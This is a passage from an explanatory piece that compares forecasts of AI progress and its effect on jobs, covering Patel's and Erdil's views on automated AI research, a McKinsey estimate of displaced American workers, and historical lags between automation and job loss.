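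In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his mind within about three months, impressed by how fast AI had advanced in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. He thinks AI research is similar, because researchers can measure whether a change improves a model. Once AI can do that research, he expects it to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects the resulting systems to learn other jobs too.

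Erdil doubts the middle step because better AI would still have limited computing power and data, and he doesn't think there is enough evidence that it could use them so much more efficiently. He still expects rapid progress, including robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. Even he, the more sceptical of the two, expects AI to do all human work within the careers of many people now starting work.

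McKinsey forecasts a much more familiar kind of change. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations (range 6 million to 16 million) may need to move to new jobs, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. They expect most of the decline to be in lower-paid work, such as office support and retail, whereas Liu and colleagues predict that AI will raise demand for lower-paid occupations relative to better-paid ones. The historical data can't settle this disagreement, because Liu and colleagues had to assume which tasks AI would take over.

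People who spend their time thinking about powerful AI may also be more likely to expect it soon. Herbert Simon and Geoffrey Hinton both expected machines to replace people sooner than they did, which is a reason for caution. But experts can also be wrong in the other direction. A few years ago, many people expected AI to take longer to solve major mathematical problems than it did.

AI may be able to do a job years before people lose it. Otis designed an elevator that passengers could run themselves about 25 years before the first large office building had no operators. An AI as capable as Patel expects could shorten the delay by designing the missing equipment and planning the reorganisation. It would still need permission to do work that the law reserves for people, unless governments changed the law or failed to enforce it.
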